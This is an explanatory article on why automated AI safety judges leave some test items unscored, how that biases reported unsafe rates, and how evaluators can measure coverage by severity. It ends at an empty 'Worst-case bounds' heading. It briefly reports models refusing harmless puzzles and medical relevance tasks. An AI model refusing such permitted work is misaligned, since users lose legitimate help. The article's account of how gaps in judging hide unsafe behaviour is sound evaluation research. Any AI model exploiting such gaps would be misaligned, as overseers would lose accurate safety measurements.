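# Unscored Items in Automated AI Safety Evaluation: Bias, Reporting and Human Review

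## What does it mean for a safety evaluation to leave an item unscored?

An AI safety evaluation gives an AI model, the model under test, a set of prompts or scenarios and measures how often it behaves unsafely. Each test case, made up of a prompt and the model's response, is an item. In an automated evaluation, a second AI system, the judge, reads each item and gives a verdict on whether the response is safe. An item is unscored if it gets no verdict because the judge refuses, the judge's output is unreadable, or the software fails. An average over the remaining verdicts leaves that item out. This matters most if the unscored items contain the most dangerous requests, because the model under test can then look safer than it is.

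### From a harmful request to a published average

In September 2026, Anthropic published safety results for its model Claude Fable 5.1. When one test request asked for an injection dose, the model declined to give it but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Whether that response counts as safe depends on the grading rule. Anthropic deliberately graded conservatively, and many such responses were flagged for their procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use.

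*Model Grading*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, Inspect, describes how an automated judge reaches this kind of decision. The software copies the request, the response and a grading criterion into a template, adds instructions and sends it all to the judge. The judge reasons in writing and ends with a grade, by default C for correct or I for incorrect. A search pattern then extracts the last grade in the judge's text, so that a grade planted in the response by the model under test is not mistaken for the judge's. Safety tests often have no reference answer for each item, in which case the evaluator writes the rule for a good response into the template.

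The evaluator converts each verdict to a number, usually 1 or 0, and publishes the mean. The set with the injection request covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reported that 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses were harmless when the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), an unsafe rate of 5.33%. With the instructions used on Anthropic's own chat site, the harmless share was 99.53%. The main metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "safe completion rate", has the same form. Even a plain mean involves a choice of weights. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that weighting every request equally gives a different result from weighting every category equally when the categories differ in size. The percentage alone also doesn't show whether the judge decided every item or only nine in ten.

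The volume of transcripts has made human grading impractical. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which one AI system stages conversations with the model under test and an AI judge scores the transcripts. In its first trial, five AI systems took turns in both roles over 111 scenarios, producing 555 transcripts for each model under test. Each transcript was scored five times, which gave 2,775 scores per model and nearly 39,000 across all 14 models. Single transcripts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Anthropic had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes AI judges as the default for evaluating open-ended model behaviour.

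NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists consistency alongside scale as a strength of automated grading. It also calls for checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. Automated grading can also reduce the amount of unsafe content people have to read. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, used AI models to write its test prompts to limit data collectors' exposure to such content, and the same reasoning applies to grading. However, *AfriGuard* also found that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable as judges.

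### How an item can end

An item that has gone through this process ends in one of five ways.

| Ending | What happened | Verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The judge found the response acceptable under the rule | Yes |
| Unsafe | The judge found that the response broke the rule | Yes |
| Abstention | The judge refused to grade, a safety filter blocked it, or it withheld a decision it was unsure of | No |
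| Unreadable output | The judge answered, but the software could not extract a grade | No |
| Technical error | A network call failed, a machine stopped, or the scoring code had a bug | No |

Some abstentions are part of an evaluation's design, unlike refusals and filter blocks, which are unplanned. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, let the judge answer "N/A" when it could not properly assess a response, excluded those cases from the scores and reported their share separately. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge passes uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation and withholds a verdict if they remain uncertain. This allows a statistical guarantee, but only on the verdicts the judge returns.

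Unreadable output may persist when an item is rerun. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, found a few scores missing for some judges. The researchers had set the judges to their least random mode, and when they reran the missing items on the judges they hosted themselves, the same outputs were missing again. Evaluators also partly decide what counts as readable. One judge in that study, Qwen3.8-27B, gave 671 scores (8.0% of its total) that were off the prescribed scale, and the researchers mapped such scores onto the scale instead of discarding them.

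In practice, evaluation software may also fail to distinguish abstention from unreadable output. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's built-in judges record an item as unscored, with the reason "grader_failed", whenever the software cannot extract a grade. A judge that refuses to give a grade therefore gets the same label as one that garbles the format, though a person can tell them apart by reading the judge's text in the log. Inspect records technical errors separately. In UK AISI's example, one of four samples is correct, one is incorrect, one has a scoring error and one has an unreadable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, with two samples scored and one unscored, so the unscored count leaves out the sample with the scoring error even though it has no verdict.

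A wrong verdict is a separate problem from a missing one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models as judges on about 350 safety prompts. It found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. Wrong verdicts are counted in the average and distort it. An evaluator can find them by regrading a sample of scored items, but that sample would not include the unscored ones.

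### Whose refusal?

A safety evaluation might send a model two harmful requests. The model refuses the first, and the judge marks the response safe. The model answers the second with working instructions, and the judge refuses to grade them. The model's refusal is a target refusal, which is behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure, and it has a score. The judge's refusal is an abstention, which leaves the second response unscored. The true unsafe rate is one in two, but a script that counted every refusal in the logs as safe would report two safe responses, and a script that dropped the second item would report no unsafe responses out of one.

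Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model against several others on a benchmark with six safety items. The judge, a Claude model, was supposed to score each response from 1 to 10, but it refused to score two of the items for all six models, whatever the response said. The safety average therefore covered only four items, and the original report did not mention this. The provider's interface returns such a refusal as a normal response, not as an error. When Menezes and colleagues searched their older files, they found the same gap in all eight that used the benchmark. Six items are far too few to estimate how often judges refuse, but the case shows that a judge's refusal can go unnoticed through a whole series of reports.

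The right way to score a refusal by the target model depends on the test. Declining a harmful request is the good result, but declining a benign one is a failure, which Anthropic reports as an over-refusal rate. That rate was 0% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. Tests of knowledge usually count refusals as failures too. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect, so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. Evaluators sometimes disagree about how to score a refusal even when they agree that it happened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, which hands some requests to an older model when it refuses them. One set included the older model's answers, and the other counted every refusal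 as a failure.

Inspect's standard list of reasons separates the two kinds of refusal, reserving "refusal" for the model under test and "grader_failed" for the judge. By default, Inspect's label for a missing answer, which can include a detected refusal, is worth 0, the same as a wrong answer. This suits an exam, but it would count refusing a harmful request as a failure, so a safety evaluator has to set the values with care. Terms also vary between papers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses "abstentions" for target refusals in which the model declined to pick an option.

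### Coverage

Coverage is the share of items that received a verdict. If an evaluation has $N$ items and the judge returned usable verdicts on $V$ of them, then

$$C = \frac{V}{N}.$$

The same formula applies within a severity level $s$, where severity means how much harm an unsafe answer to the item could do:

$$C_s = \frac{V_s}{N_s}.$$

$N$ has to be the number of items the evaluator set out to score, because a count of the returned rows would leave out the missing ones. The researchers in the dental study expected 8,400 scores from each judge (1,200 responses on seven metrics) and counted missing scores against that total. Granite-4.2-30B had seven missing, a coverage of 99.9%. In *MM-JudgeBias*, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL answered "N/A" on nearly half the cases in one part of the test, so coverage there was just over 50%. Menezes and colleagues lost two of six safety items, which left coverage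 at 67%.

Overall coverage is the average of the coverage at each level, weighted by the number of items:

$$C = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{N}\,C_s.$$

A severity level with few items can therefore lose a large share of its verdicts without much effect on overall coverage. Suppose a test set has 600 items of low severity, 300 of medium and 100 of high, and the judge returns 594, 291 and 60 verdicts. Overall coverage is 94.5%, but coverage of the high-severity items is only 60%. It takes a further calculation to find how far this gap could move the unsafe rate, and a reader who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to do it.

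High coverage does not guarantee good verdicts. Granite-4.2-30B left only seven scores missing, but in one of the six test conditions it gave every response the top mark for safety, so the safety scores there were all the same and could not be used to compare responses.

Coverage in this sense also doesn't account for risks that no item tests. NAAIMES uses the same word for how well a test set spans the relevant tasks, and asks evaluators to state what their scope excludes. Closing that gap requires new items, such as the 70 scenarios Anthropic added in *Petri 2.0* (2026). A judge that had scored every old scenario would have returned no verdict on any of the new ones.

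### Who decides how severe an item is, and when

Calculating coverage by severity level requires a severity label on every item, including those that never get a verdict. One way to supply the label is to rate each request when building the test set. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 3,801 image-text pairs on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no harm, 1 to 3 minor and reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but not lethal harm, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic outcomes. About 31% of the pairs fell in the top band. The rating depends on the intent behind the request, not on how well the wording disguises it, so a euphemistic version gets the same score as a blunt one. It doesn't depend on the response either, so a request with lethal potential stays in the top band even if every model declines it.

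Evaluators can also base severity on what the model did, which is a more informative measure of harm than a label on the prompt. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents that use software tools by the worst action they take, on a scale that starts at L0, where nothing consequential happens. This catches actions that a yes-or-no score misses. With one defence in place, the attack-success rate fell to zero, but one episode (2% of the total) still reached L4.

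Levels defined by outcome are no use for coverage, though, because they would leave no common set of highest-severity items to compare across models. Without any defence, three of the four models tested stayed at L0 throughout, while GPT-4o mini reached L4 in 60% of episodes, so the same scenario would be at the bottom for one model and near the top for another.

A worse problem arises if the judge assigns severity in the same step as the verdict. When it abstains, the item gets neither, so it is missing from $N_s$ as well as $V_s$. In the example above, the 40 high-severity items without a verdict would not be counted as high-severity, and the judge would appear to have covered 60 out of 60.

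The severity labels therefore have to exist before the run and come from someone or something other than the judge. Fixing them early also stops an evaluator from lowering the severity of awkward items after seeing which ones went unscored. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which means settling the method before collecting data, and the labels can be part of that. The labeller can be a model, as when Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o assign their ratings, as long as a different model later serves as the judge. If GPT-4o did both jobs, a request it would not handle could end up with neither a severity label nor a verdict.

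## Why do automated judges fail to score some items, and are these the most severe?

Once every item has a severity label, an evaluator can check whether the missing verdicts are mainly for the most severe items. The likely pattern depends on why the verdicts are missing. Safety filters react to dangerous content, so they should stop the judge more often on severe items, while network failures are unrelated to content. Other causes, such as long transcripts and hard questions, affect severe items more often only if those items also happen to be longer or harder.

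### Filters that stop the judge's request

The prompt to a judge must include the text it grades, so a request to score instructions for making a poison contains those instructions. Several providers screen requests with a safety classifier, a separate model that detects dangerous content. The classifier may not distinguish an evaluator from someone who wants to make the poison.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes the classifiers that can stop requests to recent Claude models. They cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else in the usage policy. They can stop a request before or during the model's answer, and Anthropic advises developers to discard any partial text. If a classifier stops a judge just before it gives its grade,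 the item therefore has no score.

Blocks of this kind should be more common among more severe items, because the classifiers are meant to catch dangerous requests. But Anthropic warns that benign work can also trigger four of the five categories. It charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for them in the cyber harm and general categories, which suggests that false alarms are more common there.

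Blocks in the reasoning category can come from the evaluator's own template rather than the item being graded. Judge prompts often ask for written reasoning before the grade, and Anthropic lists a reasoning field in structured output as a common trigger. Such a template could get a harmless item blocked as easily as a dangerous one. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

In one study, a safety filter stopped a judge from scoring any item, mild or violent, so the failures did not depend on severity. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how strictly Gemini and ChatGPT moderate their answers on the web and through an API, the interface that software uses. Its 100 test statements ranged from a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square to one about how to kill a country's leader. The researchers wanted Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the judges,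 but it blocked every attempt to judge moderation, citing safety, so they relied on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models tested, and GPT-4o rated only 9% of its API responses to the same statements as moderated. The judging prompt, which combined a statement with two responses and asked about moderation, therefore seems to have set off a filter that the statements alone mostly did not.

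Filters can misfire just as badly on models under test. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of harmless puzzles hidden in stories, a provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in the formal version but accepted some of those written as prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem.

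Length matters too. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which two Chinese providers rejected ordinary encyclopedia text once the prompts grew long. Z.ai's filter stopped every prompt that contained 1,024 abstracts, and Moonshot's stopped seven of eight games at that size. Shorter prompts passed. A single paragraph could make a request of 126,000 tokens unusable. If each passage has a small, independent chance $p$ of setting off the filter, the chance that the filter blocks a prompt with $n$ passages is

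$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, this probability is about 1% for 10 passages and 63% for 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to an agent transcript of tens of thousands of tokens, so long items can go unscored more often than short ones even if they are no more dangerous.

### How a block can pass for a formatting error

Providers report a block in different ways, so Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had to compile a list of refusal markers for *JudgeSense*, which tested whether 25 judges keep their verdicts when the evaluator rewords the instructions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) and *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) record two more markers.

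| Provider | What the software receives | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A normal response (HTTP status 200) with the stop reason "refusal", and no text if the block came before any output | Anthropic |
| Google | The marker "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" | Bellibatlu and colleagues |
| Services compatible with OpenAI's interface | The finish reason "content_filter" | Bellibatlu and colleagues |
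| OpenAI | An error (HTTP status 400) with the code "invalid_prompt" | *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* |
| Azure OpenAI | An error (HTTP status 400) that cites the content management policy | *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* |

An error is hard to overlook, though a script may group it with network failures. A refusal inside a normal response is easier to miss. Unless the scoring software first checks for the provider's refusal marker, it searches the text for a grade, finds none and records the output as unreadable. A script that checks for only one provider's marker would report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out.

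Counting refusals as formatting failures can lead an evaluator to fix the wrong problem. In one of the four *JudgeSense* tasks, judges chose which of two passages was more relevant to a medical query. Over 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 answers that the software could not read. Treating every missing verdict as a formatting failure would give a failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the 751 requests that Sonnet attempted. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might rewrite the output format, which would not address the 249 refusals.

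Eight past reports left out the two safety items that went unscored in Menezes and colleagues' project, and none of them noted the omission. The averages were correct for the four remaining items, so the correction, described in October 2026, changed only the presentation. The reports now show how many items each average is based on and how often the judge refused for each model. Menezes and colleagues also reviewed earlier research on the flaws of AI judges, such as a preference for longer answers, and found no description of this one.

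In their case, the requests themselves seem to have triggered the judge's refusals. The judge would not score the same two items for any of the six models, even though the models behaved very differently. On a separate set of 218 safety items, they refused anywhere from about 3% to 97% of requests, so the judge had very probably seen both safe and unsafe responses to the two items. Because every model lost the same items, comparisons between models are less affected. The absolute safety scores could still be too high or too low, since the missing items may have been harder or easier than the other four.

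Resending a blocked item to the same judge sometimes works. OpenAI rejected four requests in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, and all four received valid answers when the researchers resent them. But in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Moonshot's filter blocked ten identical requests in a row after passing the same prompt twice, so one success doesn't show that an item will get through next time.

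### When the judge declines or is unsure

A judge can also refuse without a filter, by writing that it will not assess the material. This response is complete and has no refusal marker, so the software detects only a missing grade. *JudgeSense* counts only the refusals that the provider flags. Any refusal that Sonnet wrote in its own words would be among the 168 unreadable answers, so the true number of refusals could be higher than 249.

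Written refusals should also become more common with severity, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. But judging a dangerous text is a different task from producing one. A model might refuse to write malware but still grade it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did roughly the opposite, answering statements that it would not judge. We therefore can't infer a judge's abstention rate from how often the same model refuses users.

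Some judges are also designed to withhold uncertain verdicts, which leaves the hardest items unscored, and these need not be the most dangerous. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* measured how often judges gave verdicts on factual questions. The evaluator sets a tolerable level of error, and the judge abstains as often as it must to stay within it. With a 20% tolerance, the smallest judge, Qwen-4B, gave verdicts on fewer than 15% of the items in two knowledge-heavy test sets, while larger judges gave verdicts on more than 80%. With a 25% tolerance, even Qwen-4B scored almost every item in easier sets. Looking up evidence allowed judges to score many of the items they had left unscored, but in 14–29% of cases it made the judge less certain.

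Coverage also fell for every judge when the model under test was the stronger Llama-70B. On one of the knowledge-heavy sets, the best judge's coverage was then only 53%. If the same holds in safety testing, an evaluator who keeps the same judge and test set while the models under test improve will see more unscored items.

None of these questions was dangerous, so any link between abstention and severity has to come from difficulty. Deciding whether a chemical synthesis would work takes more expertise than recognising an insult, so a judge of this kind could well abstain more often on chemical weapons than on harassment. If the worst items in a test set are blunt threats of violence, the judge might abstain less often on those than on the milder items.

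Five of the judges in *JudgeSense* sometimes answered "UNCLEAR" when they were supposed to rate a text from 1 to 5. Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded these answers as malformed, so uncertain answers can end up in the same category as formatting errors.

### Output that is malformed or cut short

There is no obvious reason for formatting mistakes to be more common on more severe items. The dental-coach evaluation, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, audits in detail where they occurred. Gemma-4-31B-it had the most missing scores, 137 of 8,400, of which 107 were for correctness or completeness. The 137 missing scores were only 1.6% of the total, but they affected 125 of the 1,200 responses, about one in ten. Qwen3.8-27B had 54 missing scores, including 25 for instruction following, its most affected metric. Of those 25, 19 were on responses from another Qwen model. Two commercial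 judges had none, but the researchers ran them through chat interfaces, so the comparison with the other three is not exact.

Gemma's missing scores were concentrated among longer prompts. Length may also explain why correctness and completeness had the most missing scores, because only those two metrics required a reference answer in the prompt. Gemma failed to score completeness for 5 of the 35 responses that hit the length limit, compared with 50 of 1,200 overall.

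Of the 400 responses in the main comparison, all five judges scored 398 for safety but only 378 for correctness. The small number of missing safety scores is mildly reassuring, but the judges rated safety as a quality of every response, not as a level of severity, and advice on dental hygiene is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

The wording of a judge's instructions can affect whether its answer is scorable more than the item does. In the *JudgeSense* medical task, 32.7% of Sonnet's answers were unreadable under one set of instructions and 12.2% under the other, and some of the instructions did not require a one-letter answer. A judge may also fail on a whole test. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe content, but excluded its results because the output was unusable.

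A limit on output length can also leave items unscored. A judge that writes an explanation before its grade may run out of tokens, and the software may keep the fragment as its answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same 1,024 tokens partly for this reason, but did not measure how often a tighter limit would have cut off a verdict. If severe items call for longer explanations, a tight limit would cut off more of their verdicts. The responses being judged can also be cut off. Menezes and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens truncated up to 32% of responses, and they regenerated the responses from all the models in that comparison with twice the limit.

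Technical failures are usually the least worrying reason an item goes unscored. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) lost six of 13,395 trials to timeouts in *RefusalBench*, their test of how AI models respond to biology requests. They found no systematic pattern, though all six trials came from two prompts. Long transcripts take longer to process, so if the most dangerous scenarios are also the longest, they could time out more often.

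An interrupted run can do more harm than scattered timeouts. During the *JudgeSense* study, the account ran out of credit partway through a task in which judges compared two answers, leaving Sonnet with 44 of 260 comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 with 170. If an evaluator runs items in order of severity, an interruption removes the items at one end of the scale. Shuffling the items beforehand spreads the loss across all severity levels.

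### Do the most severe items lose the most verdicts?

The evidence is clearest on differences between judges. On the medical items in *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The other 23 judges refused none, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from the same company and received the same prompts. The 25 judges did not include any OpenAI models.

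Topic also matters. None of the 25 judges refused any item in the other three tasks, which covered factual accuracy, summary coherence and general preferences between answers. The medical items came from TREC-COVID, a collection of research passages and queries about COVID-19. Choosing the more relevant of two such passages is very unlikely to hurt anyone, so Sonnet seems to have refused because of the subject. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the missing verdicts are not missing at random, and their data support this well. They also warn that silent gaps get harder to notice as the material becomes more sensitive. This is plausible, but their benchmark has no severity scale to test it.

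The two items in Menezes and colleagues' study are more relevant to the question, because they belonged to a safety category and the judge refused to score them every time. But nobody ranked the six items by severity. Even if these two were the most severe, that could be chance, since a judge that refused two of the six at random would pick the two most severe one time in 15.

*RefusalBench* grades its prompts by risk. Each of its 47 sets contains three prompts that ask for the same kind of protein-design work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis, and a target involving a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Because the task is constant within each set, a difference in refusals reflects the target. Across the 19 models tested, refusals increased with each step up in risk. Grok 4.20's refusal rate was about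 79 percentage points higher at the top level than at the bottom.

The increase varied widely across models. Some refused less than 1% of all the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% and so had little room to refuse more at the highest severity. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven models refused every attempt, and three refused only 1 of 75. If judges vary this much, one judge could leave most of the highest-severity items unscored while another scored nearly all of them.

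These refusals come from target models, however, and a judge receives a different prompt. *RefusalBench* used a panel of three judges and reports their disagreements by risk level, but not their abstentions. All three judges gave different labels on 257 of 12,684 responses. Of these, 143 were at the top risk level, which made up a third of the prompts, so the judges split three ways on roughly 3.4% of responses at that level and 1.3% at the other two. All but one of these disagreements were over the kind of refusal or non-answer, so they hardly affected the measured refusal rate. But if the panel had withheld a verdict whenever all three judges disagreed, the share of verdicts lost would have been about two and a half times as large at the top level as at the other two.

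No research paper appears to report how often a judge fails to return a verdict at each level of severity. Developers hold the logs, so they could publish these figures in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The available evidence shows that missing verdicts are concentrated in certain judges and topics. Where filters and refusals are the main cause, missing verdicts are likely to become more common as severity rises, but the size of the increase is unknown, and an evaluator would have to measure it for the judge in use.

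An evaluator could adapt *RefusalBench*'s matched prompts by writing matched requests at several severity levels, pairing each with one safe and one unsafe response, and counting how often the judge abstains on each combination. The pairing matters because an unsafe response adds dangerous text. If that text helps to trigger the filter, the judge will leave unsafe responses unscored more often than safe ones to the same request, and the unsafe rate calculated from scored items alone will be too low even within a single severity level. On two items, Menezes and colleagues' judge refused regardless of the response, but two items are too few to rule out this effect in other judges.

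## How far can unscored items change the overall result?

The effect of missing verdicts on an unsafe rate depends on the share of items without a verdict and on how differently the model under test behaved on those items. An evaluator can read the share from the logs. The difference in behaviour is unknown until someone judges those items, but the evaluator can still calculate the largest error it could cause.

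### The error from dropping unscored items

Let $m$ be the unscored share (one minus coverage), $S$ the scored-only rate, and $U$ the unsafe rate that a reliable judge would have found among the unscored items. The true unsafe rate $T$ is the average of $S$ and $U$, weighted by the number of items behind each:

$$T = (1-m)S + mU.$$

Subtracting $T$ from $S$ gives the error, or bias, that comes from dropping the unscored items:

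$$S - T = m(S - U).$$

If the model was unsafe more often on the unscored items than on the scored ones, the result is negative and the model looks safer than it is. Survey researchers use the same identity to calculate the bias from people who don't answer. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines this bias with the opposite sign and notes that it grows as respondents and nonrespondents differ more and as the response rate falls.

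Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 items and the judge abstains on 60 of the 100 most severe.

| Severity | Items | Scored | Unsafe among scored | Unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 900 | 900 | 27 | 0 |
| Highest | 100 | 40 | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 31 | 60 |

Coverage is 94% overall and 40% among the highest-severity items. The scored-only unsafe rate is 31/940, or 3.3%. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 of the 60 unscored responses were unsafe. The true rate would then be 49/1,000, or 4.9%. The identity gives the same difference of 0.06 × (3.3% − 30%), or −1.6 percentage points. Even with 94% coverage, the scored-only rate would be about a third below the true rate.

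Among the highest-severity items alone, 60% are unscored, and the true unsafe rate is 22%, compared with a scored-only rate of 10%. An evaluator might reasonably give these items more weight in the overall average. If each counts ten times as much as a lower-severity item, the scored-only rate is 67/1,300, or 5.2%, and the true rate is 247/1,900, or 13.0%. This weighting raises the unscored share from 6% of the items to 32% of the total weight, so a severity-weighted score depends even more than a plain average on how many of the highest-severity items are scored.

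Health surveys show this effect with real data, because people in poor health are often the ones who don't take part. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a Belgian survey with a response rate of 61.4%. The survey's estimate of the share of people in poor health was 19% lower than that of the census, which 96.5% of people answered.

### When the error is zero or makes a model look worse

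Dropping unscored items doesn't distort the overall rate if the model was unsafe equally often on the scored and unscored items. In the example, this would require about 2 unsafe responses among the 60 unscored items. The rate within a severity level could still be wrong. In that case, the true rate for the highest-severity items would be 6%, but the scored ones alone would give 10%.

With fewer than 2, the scored-only rate would make the model look worse than it is. This could easily happen. Weidener and colleagues found that models refuse biology requests more often as the risk rises. If a filter blocks the judge because of the request, regardless of the response, the unscored items may be mostly dangerous requests that the model declined. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the model responded to the missing items as well as how severe they are.

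When the unsafe rate is low, though, the scored-only rate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If none of the 60 responses were unsafe, it would be too high by $mS$, which is 0.2 points. If all of them were, it would be too low by $m(1-S)$, which is 5.8 points. Dropped items can therefore only slightly worsen the reported result of a developer whose model has a low unsafe rate, but they may improve it a lot.

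Even many missing responses sometimes make little difference to the overall result. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, recalculated its scores using only the questions to which all 17 models had returned text. This removed 35 of 222 questions, but no model's score moved by more than 1.3 points and the top eight models kept their ranks. Claude Fable's score rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, while Gemini's fell from 64.4% to 63.4%. A score can fall because a question that one model left blank is removed for every model, including those that answered it well.

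*SlopBench* (2026), which ranks models by how repetitive their writing is, was missing much less data overall, only 1.15% of outputs, but the gaps were concentrated. GPT-5.6 Luna lacked 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, or 29%. When the researchers rescored all 18 models on complete scenarios only, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, and seven models in the middle changed places, each within its published margin of uncertainty. In both benchmarks the missing data were the models' answers, not a judge's verdicts, but the identity applies in the same way.

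The evidence from surveys is mixed too. *Against All Odds* reports that two older meta-analyses found a survey's response rate to be a poor guide to its bias, while a more recent one covering 69 papers found more bias where response rates were lower. These mixed findings are consistent with the identity, because a low response rate biases a survey only if the people who are missing would have answered differently.

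### Three kinds of missing data

To judge whether the missing items differ from the scored ones, an evaluator has to ask why they are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Statisticians now usually distinguish three classes of missing data and credit them to that paper. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the term "missing completely at random" doesn't appear in Rubin's paper and that later authors have used "missing at random" in more than one sense.

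Verdicts are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one does not depend on the item, as when a network fault hits 60 of the 1,000 items at random. On average, the unscored items then have the same unsafe rate as the scored ones, and the bias is zero.

Verdicts are missing at random if the chance depends only on something the evaluator has recorded for every item, such as severity. The name is misleading, since the losses can follow a strong pattern. In the example, the judge might abstain on 60% of the highest-severity items, but no more often on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The 60 unscored items would then resemble the 40 scored ones, so about 6 would be unsafe and the true rate would be 3.7%. The scored-only rate of 3.3% is too low because the highest-severity items make up 10% of the test set but only 4% of the verdicts. The evaluator can correct this by calculating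 the rate at each level and weighting it by the level's full size:

$$0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 3.7\%.$$

Verdicts are missing not at random if unsafe responses go unscored more often than safe ones even within a severity level. This happens if 18 of the 60 unscored responses at the top level are unsafe, because the judge has then failed to score 18 of the 22 unsafe responses at that level (82%) but only 42 of the 78 safe ones (54%). A filter that reacts to dangerous text in the response could cause this. Weighting by severity still gives 3.7%, which recovers 0.4 of the missing 1.6 percentage points.

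One cannot tell from the verdicts which kind of gap an evaluator has. The log contains the same 40 verdicts, 4 of them "unsafe", whether 6 or 18 of the unscored responses are unsafe. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) makes the general point that one cannot tell from a dataset whether its values are missing at random.

Statisticians disagree about whether recording more background variables makes it more plausible that values are missing at random. Rubin argued that it does, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Dominitz and Manski reply that this has no general foundation, and that values can be missing at random given a short list of variables but not given a longer one. When judges abstain because of filters, labels on the request, such as topic or language,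 are of limited use because they do not describe what the response contains. Information about the response itself, such as whether it opens with a refusal, should be more useful.

Evaluators who drop unscored items can also describe their result more narrowly. The dental-coach evaluation *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* presented its results as a description of the responses that every judge could score, because its missing scores were not random. Similarly, 3.3% is accurate for the 940 items the judge could score, but misleading when a reader takes it as the rate for all 1,000.

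### Why a larger test set does not remove the bias

Adding more items of the same kind does not reduce $S - U$ or $m$. With ten times as many items, the judge would abstain on about 600 instead of 60, and the gap would still be 1.6 points. The ordinary confidence interval would shrink, however, because it reflects only the chance involved in which items were included in the test.

| Items in the test | Scored-only rate | Ordinary 95% interval | True rate |
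|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 2.2% to 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 2.9% to 3.7% | 4.9% |

Both intervals exclude the true rate, and the larger test's interval is narrower, so it looks more precise. The same problem affected two 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India, which *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, and the one with a median of 2,700 overstated it by 14. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), answers from 2.3 million self-selected voters in the 2016 US election would have been no more accurate than answers from about 400 voters chosen at random.

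Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, propose a measure of uncertainty that includes the missing answers. They applied it to a New York Times poll from the summer of 2024, in which only about 1.4% of the voters called responded. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. If the pollster knew nothing about the people who didn't respond, the estimate would be 50.1%, with a margin of 49.3 points. Even an unlimited number of respondents would leave that margin unchanged if the response rate stayed the same.

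### Worst-case bounds

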